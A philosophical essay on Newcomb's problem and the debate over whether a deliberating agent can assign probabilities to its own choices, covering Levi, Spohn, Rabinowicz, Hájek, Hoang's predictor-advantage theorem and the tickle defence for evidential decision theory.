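Deciding about any item in the right-hand column is pointless, even the genetic condition, which is uncertain. So certainty can't be what makes these decisions pointless.

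An opponent might say that deciding involves picturing two possible futures, and that a person who is certain of one can't seriously picture the other. Hieronymi replies that someone can settle a yes-or-no question without taking the rejected answer seriously. A person who settles whether two times two is four rules out the answer "no" without imagining a world in which it is something else.

This reply works well when the reasons favor the forecast choice. A student who has looked up the answer to a problem can still really work through it. It is less clear how strong the adopter's certainty is. If she would back out on learning that the agency had lied to her, then she hasn't ruled out backing out, and is only sure that she won't learn anything like that. Pereboom could say that this remaining possibility is the openness he had in mind, in which case he and Hieronymi disagree only about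 agents who have completely ruled out choosing otherwise.

### "Could" as a label

Someone who wants to build an agent, or describe one exactly, needs to say what its options are. In a series of posts on the forum LessWrong in 2009, Anna Salamon asked what "could" means for a deterministic agent. She described an agent that lists some acts, works out what would happen if it took each one, scores the results and takes the act with the highest score. On her account, "could" is a label that such an agent puts on the acts it evaluates.

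A deterministic chess program might score thirty legal moves in a given position and play one of them. It will play the same move every time it meets that position with the same settings, so anyone who has run a copy knows the move in advance. The program found its move by comparing it with the other 29, so it had to treat them as moves it could make. This involved no mistake about physics, even though those moves were never going to happen.

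This sense of "could" still applies when a choice is perfectly predicted, because it doesn't depend on whether the laws of nature allow the act or on whether anyone knows what the program will do. But it doesn't determine which acts should be labelled "could". A badly written program might score an illegal move or overlook a legal one. We need something like Pereboom's second condition, that the agent would do the act if it came out best, to explain why these are mistakes. The label also doesn't determine how to work out what "would" happen after an act the agent won't take, and Salamon thought there was more than one reasonable way to do it.

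Suppose the program also keeps a record of its past games and finds the current position there. It can now predict which move it will play. It could save time by deleting the other 29 moves from its list, but then it would be playing the move because it had played it before, and if the old move was a blunder, it would never detect the mistake.

### Bets on one's own choice

Few agents are as sure of themselves as that. More often an agent has an option-credence, a probability that it assigns to its own taking of an option while it is still deciding, such as 70% for taking both boxes. Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn argued that a deliberating agent shouldn't have these at all. Levi's slogan for this was that deliberation crowds out prediction. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, separates two versions of the idea:

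- The weak thesis is that an agent who is choosing does not assign a probability of zero or one to any of its options.
- The strong thesis is that it does not assign them any probabilities.

If Hieronymi's adopter is completely certain, she is a counterexample to both the weak thesis and the strong one. Someone who doubts that she is completely certain could accept the weak thesis and still reject the strong one.

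Spohn's first argument, from 1977, depends on measuring probabilities by bets. If a person is just as willing to buy as to sell a bet that costs $60 and pays $100 if it rains, we can say her probability for rain is 60%. The ratio of price to payout is her "betting rate" for rain, and it should stay the same whatever the size of the bet.

The method fails when the bet is on the bettor's own choice. Rabinowicz gives figures that we can attach to a man who is deciding whether to go to the cinema. He would rather stay at home, and the difference is worth $4 to him. Someone offers him one of two bets on his going:

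| Price of the bet | Payout if he goes | Price ÷ payout | Net gain if he goes | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $15 | 2/3 | $5 | Buy the bet and go |
| $4 | $6 | 2/3 | $2 | Refuse the bet and stay at home |

The ratio is the same in both rows, so if he followed a betting rate, he would take both bets or neither. But only the gain matters to him, and five dollars is enough to make up for missing a night at home, while two dollars isn't. He should even pay $95 for a bet that pays $100, which would suggest he was 95% confident of an outing he had no plans to make. The bet changes his options by adding a reward for going.

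Rabinowicz objects that the man should buy the $10 bet only if he trusts himself to go afterwards. If he might stay home anyway, he risks losing $10 to gain $5. Spohn's argument therefore assumes that the man is certain he will act rationally. But if he is certain of that and can work out which act is rational, he is certain what he will do, which is impossible for a deliberator under the weak thesis.

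A defender needs only the weaker claim that the offer makes the man more likely to go, because the offer then changes the probability it was supposed to measure. But a bet on next month's outing would do the same, and Levi never wanted to say that people can't predict what they will choose next month. To avoid this problem, Rabinowicz considers bets that the man forgets as soon as he makes them, which give him no extra reason to go next month. This doesn't help with tonight's choice, because if he decides about the bet and the outing at the same moment, he has no time to forget.

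Rabinowicz grants that the man has no betting rate for the choice in front of him, but concludes that bets are the wrong way to measure the man's probability, not that he has none. Similarly, a cold thermometer changes the temperature of a thimble of warm water, but the water already had a temperature. James Joyce, a causal decision theorist, gave Levi the same reply in 2002. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, quote him as saying that the failure of ordinary wagers shows only that credences about one's own options are hard to measure, not that they are incoherent.

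Rabinowicz also describes a betting arrangement that would not influence the choice. The man agrees to a price of $6 for a bet that pays $10 if he goes to the cinema, and the other party then decides whether he must buy the bet or sell it. Since he has no idea which it will be, he gets no new reason to go or to stay. If his credence in going is 60%, buying and selling both break even on average, and he can accept the price. If it is 70%, he gains $1 on average by buying but loses $1 by selling, so he will refuse if he guards against the worst case. The price he accepts therefore reveals his credence. For this to work, he must be totally ignorant of the other party's intentions, which Rabinowicz admits is rare, and must follow a cautious rule for choosing under ignorance that Levi did not share. Still, the arrangement shows that an option-credence can have some connection with betting.

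### Whether a predicted option is still an option

Levi's own argument runs the other way, from betting to certainty. Suppose that someone offers the same man a bet on his *staying at home* that costs $15 and pays $15. He now has four combinations to choose from, here valued relative to an evening at the cinema without a bet:

| | Takes the bet | Refuses the bet |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at home | $4 | $4 |
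| Goes to the cinema | −$15 | $0 |

The bet costs him nothing as long as he stays at home, which is what he prefers. So he should be willing to pay any price up to the full payout, and his betting rate for staying at home is 100%. If betting rates are credences, he is certain that he will stay at home.

Levi combines this with a form of the weak thesis, on which a deliberator must regard each option as a serious possibility. The man no longer regards going to the cinema as a serious possibility, so it is no longer an option. The same reasoning would remove every inferior option from every decision, leaving nothing for a theory of rational choice to rule out. To avoid this result, Levi denies that the man has option-credences that could be used to calculate an expected value.

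Rabinowicz replies that being willing to take a package does not mean being willing to take each part of it. A motorist stuck behind a slow truck may be happy to swerve into the next lane and accelerate, but if she doubts that she will swerve, she had better not accelerate. Similarly, the man may be happy to bet-and-stay but not to bet, if he doubts that he will stay. Levi answers in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007) that if bet-and-stay is one of the man's options, he must believe that he will carry it out if he chooses it, which rules out such doubts. If he considers the bet separately and wonders whether he will stay, he is treating his evening as something he doesn't control, and so he is not deliberating about it.

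Levi is right that a man who controls both parts of the package need not fear losing. But then the man's willingness to pay the full $15 shows that he can make sure he wins the bet, and we can infer little from it about how likely he thought he was to stay in before anyone offered him the bet. Levi says that his argument was always conditional on equating credences with betting rates. He thinks option-credences are of no use to a deliberator, but he doesn't think they are incoherent.

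The other half of the argument is that an act I'm sure I won't do is not an option for me. Levi holds this even about acts that are in my power and that I would prefer to do. Rabinowicz accepts it only for the sake of argument. He finds it more plausible that an act is not an option if I'm sure I wouldn't do it even after thinking about it, since thinking about it would then be a waste of time. But often I'm sure for another reason. A woman may be sure she won't resign today only because the idea hasn't crossed her mind, and she might resign if she thought about it for ten minutes.

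If Levi's claim were true, people would also escape blame too easily. Professor Procrastinate, a stock figure in moral philosophy, has an invitation to review a book and good reason to write the review, but he knows from long experience that he won't. If his certainty means that writing the review is not one of his options, nobody can tell him he ought to choose it, and he becomes less open to blame as his procrastination gets worse. It is more natural to say that he could write the review but is sure he won't. In Hieronymi's terms, the review depends on his decision, however certain that decision is.

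In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek (2016) rejects the arguments from betting and also the view that freedom prevents people from predicting the choices they are making. He notes that my friends regard me as a free agent and still assign probabilities to my choices, and that I do the same with my own choices for next week. If freedom doesn't prevent these predictions, defenders of the view need to explain why it would prevent me from predicting a choice I am making now.

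### Whether option-credences do any work

Spohn had a simpler argument, which he told Rabinowicz is what makes the strong thesis so attractive. An agent chooses the act it likes best, "be its probability as it may", so the act's probability is irrelevant to the choice. EDT's formula supports this, since the probability of the act itself does not appear in it. Joyce agrees that reasoning of the form "I am likely to do this, so I should" is always a fallacy.

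This is not enough to show that an agent should give up a credence it already has. The woman who hates leaving money on tables had good evidence yesterday that she would take both boxes. She still has that evidence when she starts to deliberate, and starting to deliberate doesn't weaken it. Rabinowicz adds that the credence may help her by letting her spend less time on an unattractive option she is very unlikely to choose. Such credences also help explain why some people go back and forth when leaning toward an act is evidence that it will turn out badly. Spohn replied that these are facts about the process of deliberation, and that decision theory was never a good theory of that process.

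Joyce gives option-credences a larger role, since he thinks they help to explain how an act comes about, though they don't justify it. A person who sees an act as under her control believes that if she decides on it, she will do it, so once she has a probability for deciding on it, she also has one for doing it. In Joyce's model, her confidence that she will decide on the act rises and falls with how good it looks to her, and she has made her decision when that confidence reaches certainty. This need not be wishful thinking, because beliefs about one's own decisions are unusual in being self-fulfilling. If believing that she has decided on the act makes it true that she has, the belief supplies its own evidence.

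Hájek asks what we would have to give up if we banned credences about choices we are still deliberating over. Someone who will choose between red and white wine at 7 p.m. may think in the afternoon that she is equally likely to choose either. On the strong thesis, she must lose this credence when she opens the wine list and regain it when she has ordered, though she has learned nothing in between that would justify either change. While reading the list, she also couldn't say that she is more likely to order the red than to drink a shot of petrol. And if a dean raises a job offer by $10,000 while a candidate is still deciding, it seems natural for the candidate to become more confident that she will accept.

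Gaps in an agent's probabilities for his own choices also create gaps in his probabilities for other events. Hájek imagines deciding between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, when he believes that his wife will worry if and only if he chooses Iraq. If he may not assign a probability to choosing Iraq, he may not assign one to her worrying either.

In Newcomb's problem, the gap spreads to the opaque box. Suppose that the predictor is right about 99% of one-boxers and 99% of two-boxers, and that the agent thinks it 70% likely that the million is there. Its credence in one-boxing then has to be

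(0.70 − 0.01) / (0.99 − 0.01) ≈ 0.70.

So an agent that accepts those accuracy figures and the strong thesis may not have any view about how likely the box is to be full. Both Spohn and Levi accept that the thesis extends to everything correlated with the act.

Levi concludes that Newcomb's problem, as usually stated, is not a proper decision problem. He takes the predictor's reliability to mean that if the forecast is one-boxing, the agent will very probably one-box. But EDT needs the probability of each forecast given the agent's choice. To get this from the predictor's reliability, the agent has to say how likely each forecast is, which commits it to option-credences. The agent can skip this step if the problem states the predictor's accuracy separately for each choice, because those figures are the probabilities EDT needs.

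A careless statement of the problem can go wrong in another way. Rabinowicz shows that if an agent has conditional probabilities in both directions, they fix the unconditional ones. Let x be the probability that the agent one-boxes and y the probability that the box is full, and make the predictor 99% reliable in both directions. Then

x = 0.99y + 0.01(1 − y) and y = 0.99x + 0.01(1 − x).

The only solution is x = y = 0.5. An agent who believes all four figures must think itself equally likely to take one box or both. Once it begins to favor one choice, at least one of the figures has to change.

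### How much of the dispute is verbal

Liu and Price think that the two sides often use the same words for different things. In the model Frank Ramsey proposed in 1926, having a credence is nothing more than being disposed to accept some bets and refuse others. Liu and Price compare the agent's choices to a bank of switches. The settings reveal the agent's credences about the rest of the world, and the model has no place for a further credence about one of the settings. The strong thesis therefore holds for present choices within Ramsey's model, but it is easy to build a model in which it fails. Suppose the agent carries a phone that forecasts its choices from its browsing history, and we count the phone's probabilities as the agent's whenever the agent has none of its own. The combined agent then has credences about its own present choices.

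Joyce and Levi disagree about whether agents can predict their own choices while deliberating. Joyce counts an intention as partly a belief about what one will do, so forming an intention involves forming such a belief. Levi did not dispute that deliberators form intentions, only that they can usefully forecast their choice from evidence, as they would forecast a stranger's. Joyce comes close to agreeing, because he holds that while a free agent is deciding, it may ignore evidence about what it is likely to do.

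*Heart of DARCness* (Liu and Price 2019) draws on Richard Moran's work on self-knowledge to identify a sound point behind the verbal dispute. If someone asks me whether I believe it is raining, I look out of the window rather than examine my state of mind. Philosophers call the question about my belief "transparent" to the question about the weather. Questions about what I am about to do work the same way. Liu and Price imagine a guest at a bed and breakfast whose host asks whether he will have toast, and then whether he expects to order toast today. The second question gives the guest nothing new to consider, so he can only go back to the first and decide about the toast. If the host asks whether he expects to order toast tomorrow, the guest can consult his habits.

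Liu and Price answer Hájek's complaint about gaps with a different comparison. Miss Marple was 75% confident before lunch that the butler did it. At lunch she learned something important, and now she is pacing the garden. It would be misleading to report that she is 75% confident, and she has no new figure yet. Anyone who takes time to update will have gaps like this, so they don't find a similar gap during deliberation alarming.

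The comparison is limited because Marple has new evidence and the woman opening the wine list doesn't. Liu and Price answer that, because of transparency, a person who begins to deliberate stops treating her choice as a matter for evidence at all. That seems too strong if Hieronymi has described the adopter correctly. The adopter believes her friend's forecast while she deliberates, and she can act on it by clearing out the spare room. Liu and Price might call her belief a leftover record, like the old time on an airport arrivals board whose flaps are still turning. But she can sensibly rely on the forecast, whereas a traveller shouldn't rely on the old time. Transparency does establish that she can't use the forecast to decide whether to adopt. Everyone in this dispute could accept that, and it is compatible with option-credences.

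### Resolutions that one will probably break

In *Deliberation and prediction*, Vavova takes the middle position that deliberation complicates prediction but does not rule it out. She borrows Berislav Marušić's example of someone who is considering running a marathon but has kept only about 30% of her exercise resolutions. Believing that she will stick to the training goes against her evidence, but if she believes that she won't, it is hard to see how she can sincerely resolve to do it. Vavova compares this with a case in which the runner is sure to train but needs to win a place in a lottery, which she has a 30% chance of doing.

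A bookmaker should offer the same odds on both runners. Vavova argues that the runner should treat the cases differently, because keeping up the training is up to her and winning the lottery isn't. If she thinks of her willpower as a lottery, she misjudges what she controls, which may cause her to fail. She shouldn't ignore her record either. A smoker who forgets how often people fail to quit may try to quit alone in the most stressful month of the year.

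Vavova suggests two ways to put this in terms of probabilities. The runner might accept that her chance of success is 30% and yet be more than 30% confident that she will succeed, which breaks the usual rule that credences should match known chances. Or she might regard a track record as weaker evidence about something that is up to her than about a lottery. The first suggestion seems to have a drawback, because if the runner is 60% confident and the record is accurate, she will lose money on average on small bets about her training. The second avoids this by allowing that 30% might be the wrong figure for her.

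Most of the uncertainty in the marathon case concerns choices the runner will face later, on cold mornings in February, and even Levi allows agents to predict their later choices. Vavova says deliberation complicates prediction only to the extent that the act is hard to do. Reaching for a box is easy, so her view gives the agent in Newcomb's problem little reason to distrust its option-credences.

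Expecting to choose badly raises the question of whether one may use that forecast as a reason for acting. Hieronymi discusses two versions of an example from Stephen White. In the first, Pierre is bad at keeping secrets and expects to betray a friend's confidence sooner or later, so he does it now, while it will make him popular. In the second, he tells the secret now because he expects that he would otherwise blurt it out later, when it would do far more damage. Pierre reasons from the same forecast in both versions, but he seems to be making excuses only in the first. Hieronymi concludes that the first Pierre goes wrong by acting on the sort of reason that he himself thinks is a bad one for telling secrets, not by treating a prediction of his own choice as a reason.

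### Options with probability zero

Hieronymi thinks that even an agent that is completely certain of its choice can still deliberate. But standard EDT can't compare such an agent's options.

Let p be the agent's credence that it will one-box, and suppose that the predictor is right about 99% of one-boxers. The probability that the agent one-boxes *and* finds the million is 0.99p. To get the probability of the million given one-boxing, EDT divides this by p:

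0.99p / p = 0.99.

The answer is the same whether p is a half or one in a billion, so one-boxing is worth $990,000 even to an agent that is nearly sure it will two-box. The division fails only when p is exactly zero. The expected utility of one-boxing is then undefined, so the formula can't rank it above or below two-boxing. Likewise, an agent that is certain it will one-box can't calculate an expected utility for two-boxing, so it can't use the formula to confirm that its choice is the right one.

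The strong thesis also leaves the conditional probability undefined, because if p doesn't exist, the agent can't divide by it. Spohn counted this against EDT. A common repair for both problems is to treat conditional probability as basic instead of defining it as a ratio. Ramsey thought it plainly possible to believe one thing to some degree *given* another without having any definite degree of belief in the other. Hájek has long argued for the same change, pointing out that the probability of a statement given itself should be one, even if the statement has no probability of its own. Rabinowicz adds that Jeffrey's original version of EDT would need some changes to accommodate this, since it assigns probabilities to acts along with everything else.

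The repair gives the certain agent numbers to compare, but it doesn't determine what they are. The agent's other credences fix the probability of the million given one-boxing only while p is above zero. Two agents could be equally certain that they will take both boxes and agree about every unconditional probability, while one thinks that the box is full given one-boxing and the other thinks that it is empty. They would need some further reason for the difference, such as a view about how the predictor works.

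Another solution is to keep p above zero, since an agent can always allow a one-in-a-million chance that its hand will slip and take only the opaque box. But if it thinks it would one-box only by such a slip, and that the predictor can't foresee slips, then one-boxing is evidence of a slip and gives no evidence about the forecast. If the predictor wrongly forecasts one-boxing for 1% of two-boxers, the million is 1% likely to be in the box given either act. One-boxing then has an expected value of $10,000 and two-boxing $11,000, so EDT recommends the choice the agent already expected to make.

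## How much more the predictor must know than the agent

An agent can learn something new about the forecast from its own choice only if the predictor may have known something about that choice that the agent did not. An agent with all of the predictor's evidence could work out the forecast itself and would learn nothing more about it by choosing. Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, calculates how large the predictor's advantage must be for one-boxing to be better news than two-boxing.

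### A predictor with more data

Hoang separates the part of an agent that forms beliefs from the part that chooses. The belief-forming part treats the coming choice like any other uncertain event and gives one-boxing a probability p, which is the agent's option-credence. Hoang requires p to be strictly between zero and one, since the conditional probabilities would otherwise be undefined. He thinks this is realistic, because even if the belief-forming part inspected the choosing part closely a few seconds ago, it can't be sure nothing has changed since.

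The predictor starts with the same prior as the agent, meaning the same probabilities before any evidence, but has all of the agent's data and more. It uses these data to calculate its own probability, ω, that the agent will one-box. It then tosses a coin weighted to land heads with probability ω, and puts a large reward R in the opaque box if it lands heads. The transparent box holds a smaller reward r. When ω is exactly zero or one, the outcome of the toss is certain, and this is the standard problem with a perfect predictor.

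The agent doesn't know ω, but it can assign probabilities to the values ω might take. Hoang writes σ² for the variance of ω under those probabilities, which is the average squared distance of ω from its mean. The square root, σ, is easier to picture. If the agent thinks ω is equally likely to be 40% or 60%, σ is 10 percentage points. If the agent thinks the predictor's extra data are useless, it takes ω to be equal to p, and σ is zero.

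### What each choice reveals about the box

The derivation needs only ordinary probability theory.

1. Suppose the agent's belief-forming part learned the value of ω. It should then adopt ω as its own probability, because the predictor began with the same prior and has taken account of everything the agent knows. So P(one-box | ω) = ω.
2. The agent's present credence p must therefore be the average of the values that ω might have: p = E[ω].
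3. For any given ω, the box is full with probability ω. Averaging again, P(full) = E[ω] = p.
4. Once ω is given, the coin toss and the choice are independent, so the probability that the box is full *and* the agent one-boxes is ω × ω. Averaged over the possible values of ω, this is E[ω²], which equals p² + σ² by the definition of variance. Dividing by p gives

P(full | one-box) = p + σ²/p.

5. The overall probability of a full box is still p, and it must be the weighted average of the probabilities given each choice. Solving p = p(p + σ²/p) + (1 − p) × P(full | two-box) gives

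P(full | two-box) = p − σ²/(1 − p).

With forecasts of 40% and 60%, p is 50% and σ² is 0.01. The formulas give a 52% chance of a full box for a one-boxer and 48% for a two-boxer. A direct calculation for the one-boxer also gives 52%. If the agent one-boxes, there is a 60% chance the forecast was 60% and a 40% chance it was 40%, so the chance of a full box is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52.

The conditional expectations are then R(p + σ²/p) for one-boxing and R(p − σ²/(1 − p)) + r for two-boxing. One-boxing does at least as well when the difference in the chance of finding R is worth at least r. That difference is σ²/p + σ²/(1 − p), which simplifies to σ²/[p(1 − p)]. So one-boxing has the higher conditional expectation, or ties, exactly when

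r/R ≤ σ²/[p(1 − p)].

This is Hoang's second theorem. The denominator p(1 − p) is the variance of the choice from the agent's point of view, which measures how uncertain the agent is about what it will choose. The fraction on the right is the share of that variance that the agent expects the predictor's extra data to remove. It also equals the chance of a full box given one-boxing minus the chance given two-boxing.

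### How small an advantage is enough

With $1,000 in the transparent box and a possible $1,000,000 in the other, r/R is 0.001. For an agent that is evenly torn, σ² must be at least 0.001 × 0.25 = 0.00025, so σ must be at least about 1.6 percentage points. A predictor whose forecast is either 48.4% or 51.6% roughly meets this requirement.

| Spread of ω around 50% (σ) | Chance of a full box given one-boxing | Chance given two-boxing | Expected from one-boxing | Expected from two-boxing |
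|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 50% | 50% | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| about 1.6 points | 50.05% | 49.95% | $500,500 | $500,500 |
| 10 points | 52% | 48% | $520,000 | $481,000 |
| 30 points | 68% | 32% | $680,000 | $321,000 |
| 50 points | 100% | 0% | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

The second row contains the familiar 50.05% threshold. Hoang calculates that a predictor at this threshold must be able to remove a thousandth of the agent's uncertainty about its own choice.

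Two-boxing is better if σ is zero, because the predictor then knows nothing useful that the agent doesn't. From the agent's perspective, giving the predictor more data never lowers σ² and usually raises it. When the predictor is nearly omniscient, the agent is sure that ω is very close to either zero or one, so σ² approaches its maximum of p(1 − p) and the fraction approaches one. One-boxing is then better whenever R is larger than r. If the transparent box holds as much as the opaque one might, no predictor can make one-boxing better.

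Self-knowledge counts against one-boxing when the agent knows nearly as much about its choice as the predictor does. Hoang's summary, that the more an agent knows about its own choices, the more it will favor two-boxing, needs qualifying because an agent can be very sure of its choice without knowing nearly as much as the predictor. For an agent that is 99% sure it will two-box, a spread of only about 0.3 points in ω is enough to make it favor one-boxing. And if the predictor is practically omniscient, the fraction stays close to one as long as the predictor's remaining uncertainty is tiny compared with the agent's.

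### When the formula fails

The first step of the derivation assumes shared priors and nested data. Without them, a large spread in ω may reflect the predictor's overconfidence. Suppose the predictor can sort people into two equal groups, one that one-boxes 40% of the time and one that does so 60% of the time, but it weights its coin as if the rates were 10% and 90%. Using the 10% and 90% figures, the formula gives a gap of 64 percentage points between one-boxers' and two-boxers' chances of finding a full box. The true gap is 16 points, since one-boxers find a full box 58% of the time and two-boxers 42%.

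A more general condition avoids the problem. Whatever the predictor's methods, the gap equals

[P(full and one-box) − P(full) × p] / [p(1 − p)],

and one-boxing has the higher conditional expectation when this is greater than r/R. Shared priors and nested data are what allow us to replace the top line with σ². Hoang accepts that correlation is all that is really needed, but he leaves the general case unproved. He thinks it the most realistic one, because agents and predictors usually have different data. The agent remembers what it was thinking this morning, and the predictor has records of thousands of other people. Hoang expects that more data on the predictor's side will still favor one-boxing, and that an agent unsure of the predictor's prior will one-box if the predictor seems close enough to omniscient, but he offers the second claim only as a conjecture.

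The result also changes if the agent has more data than the predictor. The agent can then work out ω, so only the coin toss remains uncertain. If the toss is independent of the choice given the agent's data, the chance of a full box is the same for either choice and two-boxing is better by exactly r. (The derivation above assumed something weaker, that the toss and the choice are independent given ω, which the agent didn't know.) If the predictor instead fills the box whenever ω is at least 50%, without tossing a coin, this agent knows whether the box is full and should again take both. Hoang mentions an exception, in which a third party who knows even more about the agent has tampered with the coin.

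### Why a defender of CDT rejects this as advice

Hoang describes one-boxing as "counterfactually" preferred when his inequality holds, by which he means only that the expected reward conditional on one-boxing is at least as high as the expected reward conditional on two-boxing. He deliberately leaves out the do-operator, which some versions of CDT use to represent setting an act by intervention. His "counterfactual" is therefore a conditional expectation of the kind EDT uses, and the theorem gives the conditions under which EDT recommends one-boxing. It doesn't establish what a two-boxer would have found if she had left the $1,000 behind.

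On CDT, the probability of a full box in this model is p whatever the agent does, so two-boxing is worth r more for every value of σ. Splitting the cases by forecast makes the objection vivid:

| | Forecast was 40% | Forecast was 60% | Agent doesn't know which |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | $400,000 | $600,000 | $520,000 |
| Two-boxing | $401,000 | $601,000 | $481,000 |

Two-boxing is better in each of the first two columns. One-boxing looks better in the last column only because one-boxers are more likely to be in the 60% group, and an agent can't change its group by taking only one box.

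*Egan and Agents* adds an argument meant to appeal to evidentialists too. Under EDT, the agent compares two options by supposing each in turn and trusting what it indicates about the opaque box. Supposing that it takes both boxes makes the opaque box seem likely to be empty, and supposing that it takes only the opaque box makes that box seem likely to be full. Since the contents are already settled, the agent knows in advance that one of these suppositions will mislead it about them. An evidentialist can answer that fallible evidence always has this feature and that the agent doesn't know which supposition is misleading.

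### The tickle defence

Some evidentialists agree that a rational agent should take both boxes and argue that EDT, properly applied, recommends doing so. Their argument is easiest to follow in a medical case imagined by Huw Price, which has the same structure as the smoking lesion. Coco loves chocolate and lives in a world where a bodily state makes people eat chocolate and later gives them a migraine. The chocolate itself is harmless, but EDT seems to recommend giving it up.

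But suppose that the bodily state leads to eating only by way of a craving, and that Coco can feel his cravings. Some invented figures for 1,000 evenings show what follows:

| | Coco eats chocolate | Coco does not eat chocolate |
|---|---|---|
| Evenings with a craving | 450, of which 360 end in migraine (80%) | 50, of which 40 end in migraine (80%) |
| Evenings without a craving | 50, of which 5 end in migraine (10%) | 450, of which 45 end in migraine (10%) |
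| All evenings | 500, of which 365 end in migraine (73%) | 500, of which 85 end in migraine (17%) |

Once Coco knows that he has a craving, his chance of a migraine is 80% whether he eats the chocolate or not, so EDT lets him enjoy it. If he ignored the craving, eating the chocolate would be very bad news. Philosophers say that the craving "screens off" the migraine from the eating. A fact T screens off a state S from an act A if P(S | A and T) = P(S | T), so that someone who already knows T learns nothing about S from A. Philosophers call an inner signal that does this a "tickle".

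People facing Newcomb's predictor don't normally feel a tickle that reveals the contents of the box. Ellery Eells argued in the early 1980s that a rational agent has something as good, namely knowledge of its own beliefs and desires, which he called a "metatickle". Armendt (1988), in *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory*, reduces the argument to three premises:

- A rational agent's choices depend only on its beliefs, its desires and its deliberation, and the agent knows this.
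- The agent is aware, or aware enough, of all three.
- If the agent sometimes fails to carry out its choices, these slips are no more likely in one direction than in the other, given the state of the world.

By the first premise, only the agent's beliefs and desires influence its choice, so whatever the predictor detected in the agent must influence the choice through them. The agent knows those beliefs and desires, so it already has the evidence that made the forecast accurate and learns nothing more about the box from its act. The probability of a full box is then the same conditional on one-boxing as on two-boxing, and EDT recommends two-boxing by the same $1,000 margin as CDT.

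In Hoang's model, this is the case in which σ is zero. Eells and Hoang both use evidential expected utility and agree on the arithmetic, but they reach different recommendations because Eells's agent knows everything relevant that the predictor knows about it, while Hoang's agent may not. José Luis Bermúdez draws a different conclusion from much the same idea. Gallow writes in *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed* that Bermúdez thinks people in realistic cases can find out beforehand whatever is readily available about the prediction, so EDT and CDT agree and the case isn't a Newcomb problem.

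### Whether deliberation gives the agent the predictor's evidence

An agent could know all its beliefs and desires and still not know what they will lead it to do. Hoang notes that a system that knows its own decision algorithm and all its inputs may still have to run the algorithm to learn the output. A predictor that had already run the calculation would know the output before the agent did. For a metatickle to work, the agent must therefore know more than the beliefs and desires it starts with.

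Jeffrey's version of the defence allows for this. He held that agents act on the credences and desires they have at the *end* of deliberation, and that by then they learn nothing further from the act. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, examines whether deliberation can bring an agent to that point. He starts from a model by Brian Skyrms in which the agent grows more confident that it will choose whichever act EDT currently ranks higher. Skyrms also assumed that the gap between the two conditional probabilities shrinks smoothly to zero as the agent becomes certain of either choice.

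Suppose that the gap is 98 points when the agent is evenly torn, and that it is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the agent's probability of one-boxing. One-boxing looks much better at first, so the agent becomes more confident that it will one-box, which shrinks the gap. At about 99.97% confidence, the gap is a tenth of a point and the two acts have equal expected value. If the agent becomes any surer, two-boxing looks better and its confidence falls back. The agent therefore stays nearly sure of one-boxing but, in Skyrms's words, "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". Only an agent that starts out more than about 99.97% sure of two-boxing ends up certain of two-boxing.

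Huttegger thinks Skyrms links self-knowledge too closely to having made up one's mind. An undecided agent can also learn about its own attitudes, and as long as the act and the box's contents are correlated, there may be more to learn. He therefore lets the gap shrink throughout deliberation, even when the two acts are tied. The agent may lean toward one-boxing for a while, but once the gap is small enough, it shifts toward two-boxing and eventually becomes certain that it will two-box.

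| What happens to the gap during deliberation | Where an agent following EDT ends up |
|---|---|
| It stays large | One-boxing, from almost any starting point |
| It shrinks only as the agent becomes certain of a choice | Stuck just short of certainty about one-boxing, or two-boxing if nearly certain of that from the start |
| It keeps shrinking while the agent is undecided | Two-boxing |

The last model answers Skyrms, but it assumes that deliberation can uncover the evidence that matters. Huttegger acknowledges that this assumption fails for an agent who believes the predictor knows more than the agent does about how the agent makes decisions. He sees nothing obviously irrational in that belief.

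### How complete self-knowledge would have to be

For the tickle defence to work, the gap only has to be smaller than r/R. With the sums philosophers usually discuss, that is a tenth of a percentage point. Gallow describes a predictor who scanned the agent's brain several years ago and is right about 60% of one-boxers and 60% of two-boxers, which makes a gap of 20 points. Self-knowledge would have to eliminate more than 99.5% of that gap before EDT recommended two-boxing. If the transparent box held $500,000, any gap below 50 points would be small enough, so the agent in Gallow's case would need no special self-knowledge.

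Lewis granted that a fully rational agent would never face a Newcomb problem, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But he thought decision theory should also advise people who can't tell how strong their desires are until they act, or whose choices are influenced by something other than beliefs and desires. Huttegger replies that we should compare the best versions of EDT and CDT, and that CDT is also demanding, because its users must weigh every relevant causal relationship. He says an agent acts with "integrity" if its choice depends only on its credences, its utilities and a decision rule it accepts. He thinks EDT and CDT recommend different choices only for agents who expect to lack integrity.

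This narrows the disagreement, but it leaves out much of what makes Newcomb's problem interesting, because the problem is about a predictor who knows the agent better than she knows herself. A defence that works only without such a predictor shows that EDT is safe for agents with unusual insight, but it doesn't help an ordinary person who has good reason to think the predictor knows her better than she knows herself. CDT gives her the same recommendation whether or not the predictor does.

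Even when an agent knows its own motives perfectly, slips of the hand can leave its act correlated with the prediction. Armendt, who defends CDT, uses an example from Bas van Fraassen in which two prisoners each choose whether to betray the other. Each does better by betraying, whatever the other does. They reason alike and tend to slip alike, so if one means to betray but stays silent by mistake, the other probably does the same. Knowing one's own motives doesn't screen off this correlation, because the slips don't come from motives. The same kind of correlation can arise in Newcomb's problem if the predictor can foresee slips. Suppose an agent has firmly chosen both boxes, but its hand sometimes takes only one. The predictor foresees 99% of these accidents and fills the box whenever it foresees one. One-boxing then indicates a full box with 99% probability, even though the agent knows everything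 about its own reasons.

Eells and Elliott Sober answered that, to the extent that slips maintain the correlation, the situation is not one for rational choice. Armendt replied that an agent whose hand slips now and then still has a decision to make. This seems right, because if the hand does what the agent chooses 98% of the time, the choice clearly matters.

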